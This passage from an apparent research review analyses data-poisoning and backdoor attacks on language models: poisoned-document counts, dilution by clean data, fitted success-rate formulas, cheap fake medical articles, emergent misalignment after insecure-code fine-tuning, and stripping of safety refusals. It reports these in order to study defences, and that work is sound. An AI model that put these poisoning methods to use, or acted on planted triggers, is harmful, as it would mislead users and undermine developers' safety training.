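The main comparison varied model size and data together, so it can't show whether clean data dilutes the poison. Additional runs with the smaller models varied the amount of data at each size, training the 600-million-parameter model on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens and the 2-billion-parameter model on 20, 40 or 80 billion. Whatever the amount of data, the backdoor appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents, roughly 150 to 250 for the 600-million-parameter model and 100 to 200 for the 2-billion-parameter model.

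A fourfold range of data is fairly narrow, though. Suppose the number of poisoned documents needed grew with the 0.3 power of the clean data, the exponent used as an example earlier. Four times as much data would raise that number by only about half, say from 150 to 225, and a change that small could be hard to see in curves this noisy.

Souly and colleagues tested a wider range of poison shares, from 0.1% to 5%, using Pythia, a family of open models from EleutherAI with saved copies, or checkpoints, from throughout training. They resumed pretraining the 6.9-billion-parameter model from its midpoint, adding examples that switched from English to German after a trigger. This payload is more demanding than gibberish because the model has to keep writing sensible text. After the same number of poisoned examples, a model at the lowest share had read about fifty times as much clean text as one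 at the highest. The attack success rate still depended on the number of poisoned examples and differed little between shares.

The share of poisoned examples in each poisoned batch had a clearer effect. The model processed a batch of 1,024 examples before each update to its parameters. With 10%, 25% or 50% of a batch poisoned, the attack needed more poisoned examples in total at higher densities. At a given density, it did not matter whether poisoned batches came at every step, every second step or every fifth. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, so 500 poisoned examples in one batch teach it less than 500 spread over several.

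This also means that a count from one experiment may not carry over to another. In a further test, Pythia was trained on batches made up entirely of poison, and the backdoor was strong after four batches. Those contained 4,096 examples, far more than the 250 documents that were enough for the gibberish backdoor. The payloads also differ, so how densely the poison was packed may not explain the whole difference. Poison from the web would probably never be dense enough for this to matter, because it would be scattered among billions of clean documents.

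The same test was run from three checkpoints, taken after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 steps of clean pretraining. The latest had been trained on four times as much clean text as the earliest, but all three learned the backdoor from about the same number of poisoned batches.

### A hundred times more clean data in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning takes less compute than pretraining, so it can be tested over a much wider range of dataset sizes. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. For every poisoned example, they added one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. The rest of the data was harmless.

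The attack success rate depended largely on the number of poisoned examples and little on the amount of clean data. The same was true of GPT-3.5 Turbo when fine-tuned through OpenAI's commercial service. For a version of the German backdoor, the success rate passed 80% between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The evidence is weaker for the largest dataset, where cost limited the experiment to one or two runs for each number of poisoned examples.

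The learning rate had a much larger effect. With 1,000 examples in total, GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 20 poisoned ones to pass 80% at the highest learning rate tested, but 90 at the lowest, which was a sixteenth as high. So the number needed is nearly constant only while the other training settings stay fixed. Developers usually train larger models at lower learning rates, so if larger models do learn more from each poisoned example, the lower rates could partly hide this when model size and data grow together.

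When the Llama model saw all its harmless examples before any poisoned ones, it needed more poisoned examples to learn the backdoor after 10,000 harmless examples than after 1,000. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this, but they suspect that harmless fine-tuning somehow leaves the model in a state from which the backdoor is harder to learn. An attacker whose examples are mixed evenly through the data does not face this obstacle.

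### The fitted equations

Souly and colleagues also looked for formulas to describe these results. They used symbolic regression, in which a program tries many combinations of simple operations and keeps the ones that fit best. For Llama, it produced

success rate = 0.86 × D^(−0.86^n)

where n is the number of poisoned examples and D is the total number of examples. As n grows, 0.86^n shrinks towards zero, so D^(−0.86^n) approaches 1 and the success rate levels off at 86%.

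Setting the left side to 0.80 and taking logarithms gives the number of poisoned examples, n, needed for 80% success: 0.86^n × ln D = ln(0.86 ÷ 0.80) ≈ 0.072. With 1,000 training examples, ln D is 6.9 and n is about 30. With 100,000, ln D is 11.5 and n is about 34, so the attacker needs only about four more poisoned examples for a hundredfold increase in data. This is because n grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of D. For a trillion examples, the formula gives about 39, but that is too far outside the range of the experiments to be trusted.

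Clean data matters more at low doses. These are the success rates that the formula gives:

| Poisoned examples | 1,000 examples in total | 100,000 examples in total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 49% |
| 30 | 80% | 76% |
| 40 | 85% | 84% |

A hundred times more data cuts the attack's success rate by more than half when there are 10 poisoned examples, but makes almost no difference when there are 40. The table also shows that the poison share can be misleading. An attack with 10 poisoned examples in 1,000 (1% of the data) succeeds 19% of the time, while one with 40 in 100,000 (0.04%) succeeds 84% of the time.

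The formula for the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo has a similar form:

success rate = (2 ÷ D)^(0.9^n)

The formula implies that 80% success takes about 32 poisoned examples with the smallest dataset and 37 with the largest, well below the 50 to 90 observed. Rounding could explain the gap, because a fitted constant of 0.945 would round to 0.9 but give 59 and 69 examples. The slow growth with D is therefore more trustworthy than the exact numbers.

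For Pythia, the formula does not include the amount of data at all:

success rate = 0.0047^(0.37^n)

It reaches 80% when n is about 3.2. Three poisoned examples could hardly have been enough, so n probably counts fully poisoned batches here. That would fit the finding that four such batches produced a strong backdoor.

Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit almost as well, and that different permitted operations or data could change the result. They also chose the simplest formula that included the amount of data, D, so its presence in the formulas for Llama and GPT-3.5 Turbo is not in itself evidence that clean data matters. Its weak influence is, however, consistent with the direct comparisons.

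### When clean data makes a backdoor stronger

One plausible reason clean data dilutes a backdoor so little is that it rarely contains the trigger. A million ordinary documents train the model to continue ordinary text, but they contain no examples of the trigger followed by something harmless. The model can learn from them without changing what it does when the trigger appears.

Some clean data even helps the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 5,000 lists of numbers. A copy of the model had written the lists under an instruction to answer in German, in response to prompts that all contained a particular name. The lists contained no German. After training on these lists alone, the model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 similar lists, written without the instruction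 and in response to prompts that lacked the name, the model answered in German on 72% of prompts that contained the name.

Longer training does not explain this. The model still gave no German answers when trained on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps. With twenty times as many poisoned lists, it gave at most 4% of its answers in German.

Clarke and colleagues offer a simple regression as an explanation. In it, a model predicts whether to answer in German by adding a weight for the task (continuing a list of numbers) to a weight for the name. The task and the name always appear together in the poisoned data, so any two weights that add up to 1 fit equally well. Training tends to keep weights small, and in their account this puts most of the weight on the task, so using the name in a request for a short story has very little effect. The clean lists have the same task but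 no name and no German teacher, so they push the task's weight towards zero, and the name's weight then accounts for the whole effect.

The result does not depend on passing on a habit through numbers. Training a model on obsolete bird names can lead it to write as if it were the nineteenth century. Clarke and colleagues put a particular user name in the prompts of 600 such examples and added 20,000 examples with current bird names and other user names. Among answers to prompts with that particular user name, the share in the old style rose from 8% to 72%.

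The clean data has to resemble the poison. Unrelated instructions and answers weakened the effect in the German experiment. That experiment also needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, no matter how many clean ones the researchers added.

These findings may also be relevant to the Llama experiments. Souly and colleagues matched every poisoned example with a harmful request that lacked the trigger and ended in a refusal, a contrast that helps a model single out the trigger. They increased the number of these refusals in step with the poison, and all the additional clean data consisted of harmless examples. Adding a hundred times more refusals instead might produce a different result.

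### What a near-constant count implies about model size

In the earlier illustration, the strength of an attack was n × N^a ÷ D^b, where n is the poison count, N the number of parameters and D the amount of clean data. Under compute-optimal training, D is 20 times N, so the strength is proportional to n × N^(a−b). The pretraining results were about the same at every size, so a and b must be nearly equal.

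The value of b then determines the value of a. In the Llama formula, a hundredfold increase in data raises the number of poisoned examples needed from about 30 to 34, so b is roughly 0.02. If b were the same in pretraining, a would also be about 0.02, and for the gibberish payload, a 13-billion-parameter model would need only about 7% fewer poisoned documents than a 600-million-parameter model trained on the same data.

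The pretraining runs themselves varied the data only fourfold at a fixed model size, so a b as high as 0.3 could have gone undetected. If a were also 0.3, the larger model would need about 2.5 times fewer poisoned documents on equal data. The tests with Pythia and in fine-tuning make such a high value unlikely, but they used other payloads, and none involved training a model from scratch.

Anthropic summarised the result by saying that model size "does not matter" for the success of the attack. Souly and colleagues go further in the paper, giving two arguments that attacks become easier as models scale up.

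One suggestion, already mentioned, is that larger models are more susceptible to poison if clean data dilutes it at least slightly. They see this as consistent with the results of Bowen and colleagues, but their own results give it little support because they found hardly any dilution for a larger model's extra susceptibility to offset.

Their other argument, which does not depend on how models learn, is that a larger corpus draws on more of the web and so gives an attacker more places to put his documents, while the number he needs stays about the same. Suppose a developer trains on a random tenth of the web and then moves to a fifth. The corpus now includes twice as many of the attacker's pages, so he needs only half as many on the web to get 250 of them in. If success depended on the poisoned share of the corpus, the larger corpus would not help him, because the number of clean pages would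 double as well.

An attacker who can get poisoned documents into a training corpus benefits from needing a number that does not grow with the corpus, but getting them in may be difficult. Graf and colleagues calculated that planting 250 comments in a training corpus would mean trying between 100,000 and one million web pages, because most attempts would fail or filters would remove the text. Anthropic also argues that getting any chosen text into the data has always limited attackers more than the exact number of documents needed.

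### Other payloads

Gibberish may be an unusually easy behaviour to plant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the pretraining result makes poisoning more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex routine for stealing data. Anthropic gives a similar warning and adds that earlier researchers found it harder to plant insecure code or bypass safety training than to produce gibberish.

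Hu and colleagues tested a more demanding payload, trying to make command-line agents run a malicious command. At 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, 250 poisoned documents had no effect, and 50,000 gave success rates of 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, respectively, in single runs after clean post-training. The models may never have learned the backdoor from only 250 documents, or they may have learned it and lost it later.

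The number of poisoned tokens also seems to matter more than their share when the poison has no trigger. Graf and colleagues poisoned fixed shares of the training data to plant a preference for one company over another. Their larger models therefore received more poison at any given share, but some pairs of models trained at different shares received nearly the same amount. In each pair below, the larger model trained on about nine or eleven times as much data, at a tenth of the poison share. The shifts towards the favoured company are in percentage points and were measured before any fine-tuning.

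| Poisoned tokens, roughly | Smaller model | Shift | Larger model | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270,000 | 65 million, 0.01% | 9.5 | 709 million, 0.001% | 11.1 |
| 560,000 | 150 million, 0.01% | 16.0 | 1.3 billion, 0.001% | 11.2 |
| 2.7 million | 65 million, 0.1% | 18.6 | 709 million, 0.01% | 17.6 |
| 5.6 million | 150 million, 0.1% | 20.1 | 1.3 billion, 0.01% | 18.7 |

Three of the four pairs are close. By comparison, cutting the share tenfold within the 65-million-parameter model, from 0.01% to 0.001%, reduced the shift from 9.5 points to 3.0. The last two pairs are weaker evidence, because the shift seems to level off at about 20 points and any large dose would bring both models near that limit. In the second pair, the larger model shifted noticeably less, which could be due to dilution or chance. The poison also consisted of only 40 short texts per pair of companies, repeated many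 times, so the count includes repetitions of the same texts.

The poison's share of the training data may matter more when the poison damages a model's writing in general. Clean text then directly counteracts the poison by training the model to handle the same inputs correctly. Halder and colleagues found that the loss of quality roughly follows a power law in the poison share, damage ≈ C × (share)^k, and that both C and k rise with model size. At each size, they compared poisoned and clean models trained on the same number of tokens, so doubling the share also doubled the amount of poison. The comparison therefore does not show which of the two causes the damage.

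## Poison that works without a trigger

Clean data often contradicts a false belief that an attacker wants to plant, but it rarely contains a backdoor's trigger. Suppose 1,000 pages describe the right treatment for an illness and an attacker adds 250 that recommend a useless one. A model that repeats claims in proportion to how often it has read them would recommend the useless treatment 20% of the time. If the corpus grows tenfold, to 10,000 correct pages, the rate falls to 2.4%, and the attacker needs 2,500 pages in total to bring it back to 20%. A trigger word that the attacker invented would appear only on the attacker's pages in either corpus.

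Real models do more than repeat claims in proportion to how often they appear, but the amount of competing text probably matters for them too. That amount differs a lot between attacks. The false treatment competes only with pages about the illness, while poison that damages a model's writing in general competes with almost every page in the corpus. In some experiments, hardly any text competes with the poison. Bowen and colleagues, for example, mixed their political-bias examples with harmless passages from books. The company preference that Graf and colleagues planted may have depended mostly on the number of poisoned tokens because few ordinary pages compare the two companies.

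### Medical misinformation in pretraining

Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo write fake medical articles and mixed them into the Pile, a large public collection of training text. Generating 50,000 articles of about 600 tokens each cost less than $100. The researchers trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 31.4 billion tokens and models with 4 billion parameters on 104.7 billion. In the main runs, fake articles supplied 0.5% or 1.0% of the tokens. At 0.5%, each smaller model was trained on about 157 million poisoned tokens. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, the team produced 150,000 articles in total. At about 600 tokens each, these contain only about 90 million tokens, so many of them must have been used more than once in training each model.

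To measure harm, Alber and colleagues gave the models short openings, such as the name of a disease followed by the word "treatment", and reviewed hundreds of the continuations by hand. The prompts in their supplement are plain, and an ordinary user could easily type something similar, although *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of the field, calls them adversarial.

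In the most quoted result, a much smaller dose of misinformation, all of it about vaccines, raised harmful content by 4.8%. The misinformation replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, and required about 2,000 articles. Another account, Kowatek's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, reports that over 7% of answers were harmful at this share and over 10% at 0.01%. These figures are total rates and the 4.8% is an increase, so they do not conflict. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks.

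The false share of the model's training text on vaccines was higher than the overall 0.001%. Kowatek reports that the study's 60 medical topics are each mentioned more than 200,000 times on average in the Pile. Two thousand articles are about 1% of that, though this comparison is rough because one article can mention its subject many times. The same 2,000 articles would probably do more damage on a subject that few people write about. In the Pile, depression and strokes are among the most common medical terms, and the names of specific medications are among the rarest. Most of the text competing with the false articles comes from collections of medical research, which an attacker can't easily alter.

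The experiment provides little evidence about whether larger models are more vulnerable. At the same poison share, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on about 3.3 times as many poisoned tokens as a 1.3-billion-parameter one, because its training set was that much larger. The smaller models also kept a constant learning rate after a short warm-up, while the larger ones started with a lower rate that fell during training. Any of these differences could account for a difference in harm between the two sizes.

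Alber and colleagues nevertheless calculated that a similar attack on Llama 2, a much larger model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, would take 40,000 articles. They multiplied the 2,000 articles by 20 because Llama 2 trained on 20 times as much data, which assumes that the poisoned share of the training data determines the harm. That is a reasonable guess for vaccines, because a larger corpus would also contain much more clean text about them. Researchers could test it by putting the same 2,000 articles into corpora of different sizes and checking whether the harm falls as the corpus grows.

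### Bad behaviour that spreads

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of harmful data can make it misbehave in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) recounts that researchers have produced it with buggy code, wrong medical advice and examples of cheating on tasks, and that harmless versions of the same datasets have no comparable effect. One explanation is that the model learns a villainous persona during fine-tuning, which then affects its responses to unrelated prompts.

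The widest comparison of model sizes comes from Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on examples of insecure code. They trained each open model twice, with different random seeds, making one pass through 5,400 examples each time. Each trained model then completed 240 neutral sentence openings about subjects such as power, deception and violence, and another language model rated the completions from 0 to 10, with 10 fully aligned. In one opening, someone betrays the speaker's trust. After training on secure code, a model wrote that the speaker ended the friendship, while the same model trained on insecure code wrote that the speaker went after the person with a gun.

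Schreiber and Goldstein measured how much lower a model scored after insecure code than after secure code. This handles a problem that Bowen and colleagues left open, since it removes the damage that any fine-tuning does. These are the open models in which at least one run showed a statistically significant drop:

| Model | Parameters | Drop in the two runs | Significant runs | Last safe checkpoint, of 40 steps |
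|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 and 4.42 | both | 8 and 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 and 2.29 | one | 36 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 and 1.21 | both | 24 and 12 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 and 2.06 | one | 28 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 and 1.00 | one | 32 |

The correlation between model size and the average drop was 0.67 (p = 0.012) across all 13 models, including GPT-4o at an estimated 200 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest a threshold at about 200 billion parameters, because only models above that size became misaligned in both runs.

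The evidence for a threshold is weaker than the evidence for the trend. Llama-3.1-70B had a larger average drop (1.5 points) than Qwen3-235B (1.1), and missed the "consistent" category only because one of its runs was not significant. The two DeepSeek models are the same size, but the chat version fell twice as far as the base version. This may be partly because the chat version had more alignment to lose, since models that started out better aligned fell further at any given size. Schreiber and Goldstein also measured size by total parameters, even for models that use only some of them for each token. Counting only the parameters in use would give a smaller size for both of the models that became consistently misaligned.

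Training time could also explain some of the trend. In DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment appeared after step 8, when the model had already learned at least 93% of the insecure-coding skill. In Llama-3.1-70B it appeared after step 28, and in Qwen3-30B-Base after step 32. Some of the smaller models might also have become misaligned with longer training. The learning rate matters too. In GPT-4o, cutting it to 3% of the default removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the coding skill.

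All 12 models trained on bad medical advice became misaligned, and the correlation with model size was stronger, at 0.90. But many of the test questions concerned safety and harm, so part of the drop in alignment was just the behaviour that the training had taught. A test of truthfulness gives better evidence of whether the harm spread to other subjects. Only 7 of the 12 models became less truthful, and the correlation with size was 0.72.

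Comparing models within one family avoids differences between developers but covers a much narrower range of sizes. Schreiber and Goldstein cite Chua and colleagues, who trained Qwen3 models on bad medical advice. The 32-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time, compared with 0% to 9% for the 8-billion version. The 32-billion model gave no misaligned answers when trained on insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite Dickson and colleagues, who tested models of 1 to 32 billion parameters and found slightly less misalignment in the larger ones (p = 0.07). Larger models seem more susceptible overall, but most of the evidence comes from a handful of very large models, and the kind of harmful data matters at least as much as size.

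### How much good data it takes to prevent it

*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) varied the share of wrong answers in GPT-4o's fine-tuning data. Performance and safety dropped sharply even when only 10% of the data was wrong, and the paper puts the tolerable limit between 10% and 25%. Its baseline is GPT-4o before any fine-tuning, so some of the loss may come from fine-tuning itself.

These shares are thousands of times larger than the 0.001% in the vaccine experiment. This makes some sense if emergent misalignment works by teaching the model to play a villain, because every ordinary helpful answer in the data is evidence against that character. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also found that the effect depends on the fraction of wrong data. In a model trained on insecure code, further training on 200 harmless examples suppressed the effect completely.

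Mixing in good data may hide the behaviour rather than remove it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes experiments in which models trained on a mix of harmful and harmless data misbehave mainly in contexts that resemble the harmful data. In one experiment, harmful fish recipes made up 20% of the data, and the researchers compared the model's answers in marine and ordinary contexts. In effect, the clean data made the harmful behaviour depend on a trigger. Similarly, extra clean data strengthened the link to a name in Clarke and colleagues' German lists.

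In experiments that mixed insecure code with harmless conversations, average misalignment rose with the share of insecure code. On some questions, though, it peaked at a middle share and then fell. A developer who tests only a few questions could therefore misjudge how much bad data is safe.

### General damage and its power law

Halder and colleagues studied how poison affects a model's ordinary writing. They pretrained models of 135, 388, 490 and 774 million parameters. (The appendix gives the number of sizes as four but also lists a model of 1.3 billion.) The poison was either random characters or French text where the model would normally write English. The poisoned documents contained a trigger, but the published curves use only clean text, so they measure the poison's side effects and not the backdoor's success.

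The paper's power law for the relative rise in perplexity is damage ≈ C × (poison share)^k. Ten times the poison share does ten times the damage if k = 1 and a hundred times the damage if k = 2. On a chart with logarithmic axes, the law is a straight line with slope k (which the paper calls a) and a height set by C.

The surprise was that k was not a whole number. Under fairly general conditions, theory predicts that it should be exactly 2. Imagine a model with a single adjustable number θ, whose clean loss (its error on clean text) is θ² and whose loss on the poison is (θ − 1)². Clean training settles at θ = 0. If a share ε of the data is poisoned, training minimises

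(1 − ε) × θ² + ε × (θ − 1)²

and settles at θ = ε. The clean loss there is ε². The poison moves the model a distance proportional to its share, and because the bottom of a smooth valley is flat, a small move costs only the square of that distance. Halder and colleagues prove the same result for any number of parameters, provided that the clean model sits at the bottom of the valley, that the valley curves upwards in every direction, and that the losses are smooth.

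They attribute the fractional exponent to the heavy tails of real data, where rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. Limiting the influence of these examples loses some of that information, but letting them count in full also gives extreme poison more influence. In a simple case with limit T, the error from lost information is 1/T and the error from poison is ε × T. The total is smallest when T = 1/√ε, where both errors equal √ε. The damage is the square of their sum, or 4ε, so k is 1 instead of 2. The smooth argument fails because the best limit changes with the amount of poison. If the first error shrinks as T^(−β) and the second grows as ε × T^γ, then k = 2β ÷ (β + γ), which can be any number between 0 and 2.

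Halder and colleagues also solved a simplified model, a regression with many separate features, in which the exponent k depends on the amount of competing clean data. When every feature has many clean examples, they dilute the poison, and k is 1 for one typical tail. When each feature has only a few, a single poisoned example can dominate a feature. Most features are unaffected, but those the poison reaches are badly damaged, and k falls to 0.5, so cutting the poison share by a factor of 100 reduces the damage only tenfold.

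The link from this regression to language models is more speculative. Halder and colleagues argue that the length of training plays the role of T in a language model, because the model learns some patterns quickly and others very slowly. They checked for the required heavy tail in one model with 168 million parameters and found signs of it. But their theory gives a fractional exponent only if training lasts longer, in a specific proportion, as the poison share gets smaller. Their experiments compared different shares after the same amount of training, and at a fixed time every term in their formula is proportional to either the share or its square. They acknowledge the condition on training length and assume that their runs were about the right length.

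The sum of a linear and a squared term could also look like a fractional power. Over a limited range of shares, it would give a nearly straight line on a log-log plot, with a slope between 1 and 2. The measured exponent starts near 1 in both smaller and larger models, then falls in the smaller ones and rises in the larger ones as training continues. Such a sum would not easily explain the fall in the smaller models.

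### When larger models suffer less

It is tempting to read the higher C of larger models as greater vulnerability, but C is the damage that the formula would predict if all the training data were poisoned. At the small shares that matter in practice, their higher k can count for more. Take two invented models, one with C = 1 and k = 0.8 and a larger one with C = 2 and k = 1.0:

| Poison share | Damage to the smaller model | Damage to the larger model |
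|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.8% | 20% |
| 3.1% (1 in 32) | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| 1% | 2.5% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.002% |

The lines cross where ε^0.8 = 2ε, at a share of 1/32. Above that share the poison does more damage to the larger model, and below it to the smaller one. An experimenter who tested only a 10% share would therefore conclude that larger models are more vulnerable, while one who tested only 0.1% would conclude the opposite. Halder and colleagues' appendix plots the fitted lines but does not list C and k, so it gives no exact crossing point for the real lines.

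The models also differed in more than size. The smallest trained on about 64 tokens per parameter and the 774-million-parameter model on about 21, and the larger model's learning rate was more than a third lower. Since both C and k drift during training, some of the apparent effect of size may come from the larger models having trained on fewer tokens per parameter.

Extending the fitted lines down to shares such as 0.001% would be risky. Halder and colleagues deliberately used more poison than backdoor studies do, because they were looking for overall damage. Their theory also suggests that the exponent may change at very small shares, where the poison reaches only a few features and there is little clean data on each to outweigh it. In the simplified model, damage then usually falls more slowly than the fitted line predicts, which could reduce or even remove the larger model's advantage.

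## Why larger models may learn more from each poisoned example and forget it less

For poisoning to work, a poisoned example has to change the model, and the change has to survive later training on clean text. A larger model could therefore be more vulnerable because it learns more from each example or because it forgets less of it afterwards. The difference matters to a defender because a model that learns quickly will also learn quickly from corrective examples, while one that forgets slowly will keep the effects of the poison through more of its later training.

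### Sample efficiency and memorisation

Bowen et al. and Souly et al. both cite Kaplan et al. (2020) for the finding that larger language models are more sample-efficient, meaning they learn more from the same amount of data. Kaplan et al. measured test loss, a model's average error on text it did not train on, and found that it falls as a power law with model size.

Ordinary text is full of patterns that recur millions of times, though, while a backdoor depends on a link between trigger and payload that may appear in only a few hundred documents. Research on memorisation is closer to this case. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2022) found that larger models can reproduce more of their training text word for word. But a model that only recited the poisoned documents would not have a working backdoor, because the payload has to follow the trigger in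 prompts the model has never seen.

Some attacks also require the model to have a minimum level of ability. Bowen and colleagues describe an experiment by Halawi and colleagues (2024) in which the model first had to learn a cipher. GPT-4 learned it and then consistently gave harmful answers, while GPT-3.5 failed to learn it. In such cases, giving the smaller model more examples may not make the attack work.

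The number of poisoned documents needed in pretraining was nearly constant across model sizes. If sample efficiency were the only factor, larger models should have needed fewer, but they may also have forgotten more of the poison during their longer training.

### Forgetting in larger models

Neural networks often lose an old skill while learning a new one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, tested whether larger models forget less, mostly using image classifiers. They pretrained the models on about 14 million images, then trained them to classify planes, cars, birds, cats and deer, and after that dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. While learning the second group, a model with 5.7 million parameters lost about 6.5% of its accuracy on the first, compared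 with less than 0.5% for a model with 86.7 million.

Ramasesh and colleagues tested whether better models forget less simply because they learned the first task better. They stopped the first-task training of some pretrained models early, so that these models were only as accurate as models trained from scratch. The pretrained models still forgot less, and the larger ones forgot least. Among models trained from scratch, size made no clear difference to how much they forgot.

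This makes the result more relevant to a backdoor planted during fine-tuning than to one planted early in pretraining, when the model has learned little else.

One possible reason for the effect is that larger models process different inputs more separately. Inside a network, each input produces a list of numbers, called its features. Suppose that a layer's output is w · x, where x is the list of features and w the layer's weights. A training step on a new input x_B changes w in proportion to x_B, and so

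change in the old output ∝ x_A · x_B

where x_A is the list for an old input. If the two lists are orthogonal, their product is zero and the step leaves the old output alone. Ramasesh and colleagues found that the features of different classes came closer to orthogonal as pretrained models grew. A rare trigger might likewise share few features with ordinary text, especially in a large model, but they did not test backdoors.

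The number of parameters may not be the best measure of how well a model resists forgetting. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2022) found that width, the number of units in each layer, has a surprisingly strong effect on forgetting. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) summarises this result as showing that wide networks forget less than deep networks with the same number of parameters.

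Ramasesh and colleagues did only preliminary work on language models, and later results on these models are less consistent. *The impact of model size on catastrophic forgetting in Online Continual Learning* (2024) cites a study of language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters in which forgetting grew worse with size. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that forgetting did not change with size. Models of every size that were fine-tuned to high accuracy on science questions got substantially worse on older benchmarks, even though the larger models started out with better general abilities.

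Differences in training may explain some of this disagreement. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) mentions an earlier finding that longer training removed the benefit of size. Its own results suggest that the benefit depends heavily on feature learning, which is how far training changes a network's internal features instead of just recombining existing ones. *RL's Razor* found that training steps tended to harm performance on an old task more when they caused larger changes in the model's outputs on the new task. A backdoor's survival might therefore depend more on how much clean fine-tuning changes the model than on how long the fine-tuning lasts.

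Another explanation is that forgetting depends on spare capacity. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and Qiu (2026) trained small models on English and Spanish and then fine-tuned them on Spanish alone. Mixing in text the model had generated almost eliminated forgetting in a model with spare capacity. A model near its capacity could learn more Spanish only by losing some of what it knew.

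A larger model has more capacity, but compute-optimal training also gives it proportionally more text to learn, so it doesn't necessarily have a larger share of that capacity free. In Hu and colleagues' experiments with command-line agents, the backdoor survived best in the largest model. However, the smallest model trained on far more text per parameter than the largest, so it may have lost more of the backdoor because it had less capacity left, not because small models always forget more.

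*Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (Harwani and Zheng, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that large networks retain everything they learn early. Harwani and Zheng cite evidence from Huang and colleagues (2026) that capacity protects useful features from being overwritten, but their own experiments started with useless features. They trained simple image networks of different widths on random labels for 30,000 steps, then mainly on correct labels for another 120,000. The random labels resemble poison in that nothing in the later data supports them.

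Training first on random labels permanently lowered small networks' accuracy on the correct labels but made almost no difference to large ones. Networks of every size lost most of the random labels, so the large ones were better at learning something new, not at retaining what they had learned first. However, every fourth step of the later training used new random labels for a separate sample of images, which may have overwritten the old labels more directly than ordinary text overwrites a backdoor.

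Harwani and Zheng's language models did not show the same benefit of size. Models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters were trained first on code, mathematics, German or Finnish, then for the second half of training mostly on English. At all three sizes, they ended up worse at English than models that had started with it. Harwani and Zheng suggest that all three were short of capacity because the amount of text grew with the model. But the text grew more slowly than the model, from about 2.9 bytes per parameter for the smallest to 1.4 for the largest, so the largest should have had more capacity to spare.

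### Whether safety training is easier to undo in larger models

Fine-tuning may also remove safety training more easily from larger models, which would make them behave worse after poisoning even if they learned no more from the poisoned data than smaller models do. A model that refuses a dangerous request is often capable of answering it, so the poisoned data may only need to stop the refusal, without teaching the model anything new.

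Bowen and colleagues suggest comparing harmful and harmless behaviour. A researcher could fine-tune models of each size on the same number of examples of either harmful answers or a harmless habit, such as ending every reply with a proverb. Safety training does not discourage proverbs, so the safety explanation would be more plausible if larger models learned faster than smaller ones only when trained on harmful answers.

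For example, the slope that Bowen and colleagues found for harmful answers implies that a model ten times larger will score about 0.145 higher (0.063 × ln 10). If the score for the proverb habit, also on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.05 for the same increase in size, the remaining 0.1 or so could be due to weaker safety training. This comparison requires that the two behaviours be about equally hard to learn and that the scores not depend on how well the model writes. Repeating the test on base models would also help, since they have no safety training to lose.

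Existing results are mixed on whether easily removed safety training explains the greater vulnerability of larger models. The T5 models that Wan and colleagues poisoned had not been through safety training, yet the two larger ones misclassified far more hostile texts than the smallest, so its removal can't explain that difference. But in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, the chat version of DeepSeek-V3.1 showed a larger drop than the base version, which suggests that having more safety training to lose does matter.

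Bowen and colleagues' slopes fit the safety explanation fairly well. Relative to the length of each scale, the size trend for harmful answers is about three times as steep as the trend for political bias and about five times as steep as the trend for the code backdoor. One would expect roughly this order, since refusals probably matter most for harmful answers. But the three scores measure different things, and the ceiling on the political bias score may have flattened its trend.

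### Drift back towards pretraining behaviour

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, give a reason why later training might undo safety training so easily. They argue that language models are elastic, like springs. A pretrained model tends to keep its original behaviour, which they call resistance. The further fine-tuning moves the model from that behaviour, the faster it returns, which they call rebound.

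Their theory treats a language model as a program for compressing text, because a model that predicts a text well can encode it in fewer bits. It involves a very large pretraining dataset, a much smaller alignment dataset, and an even smaller third dataset that disturbs the model. As the third dataset grows, the model gets worse at compressing both of the others, by amounts that are inversely proportional to their sizes:

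size₁ × change₁ ≈ size₂ × change₂

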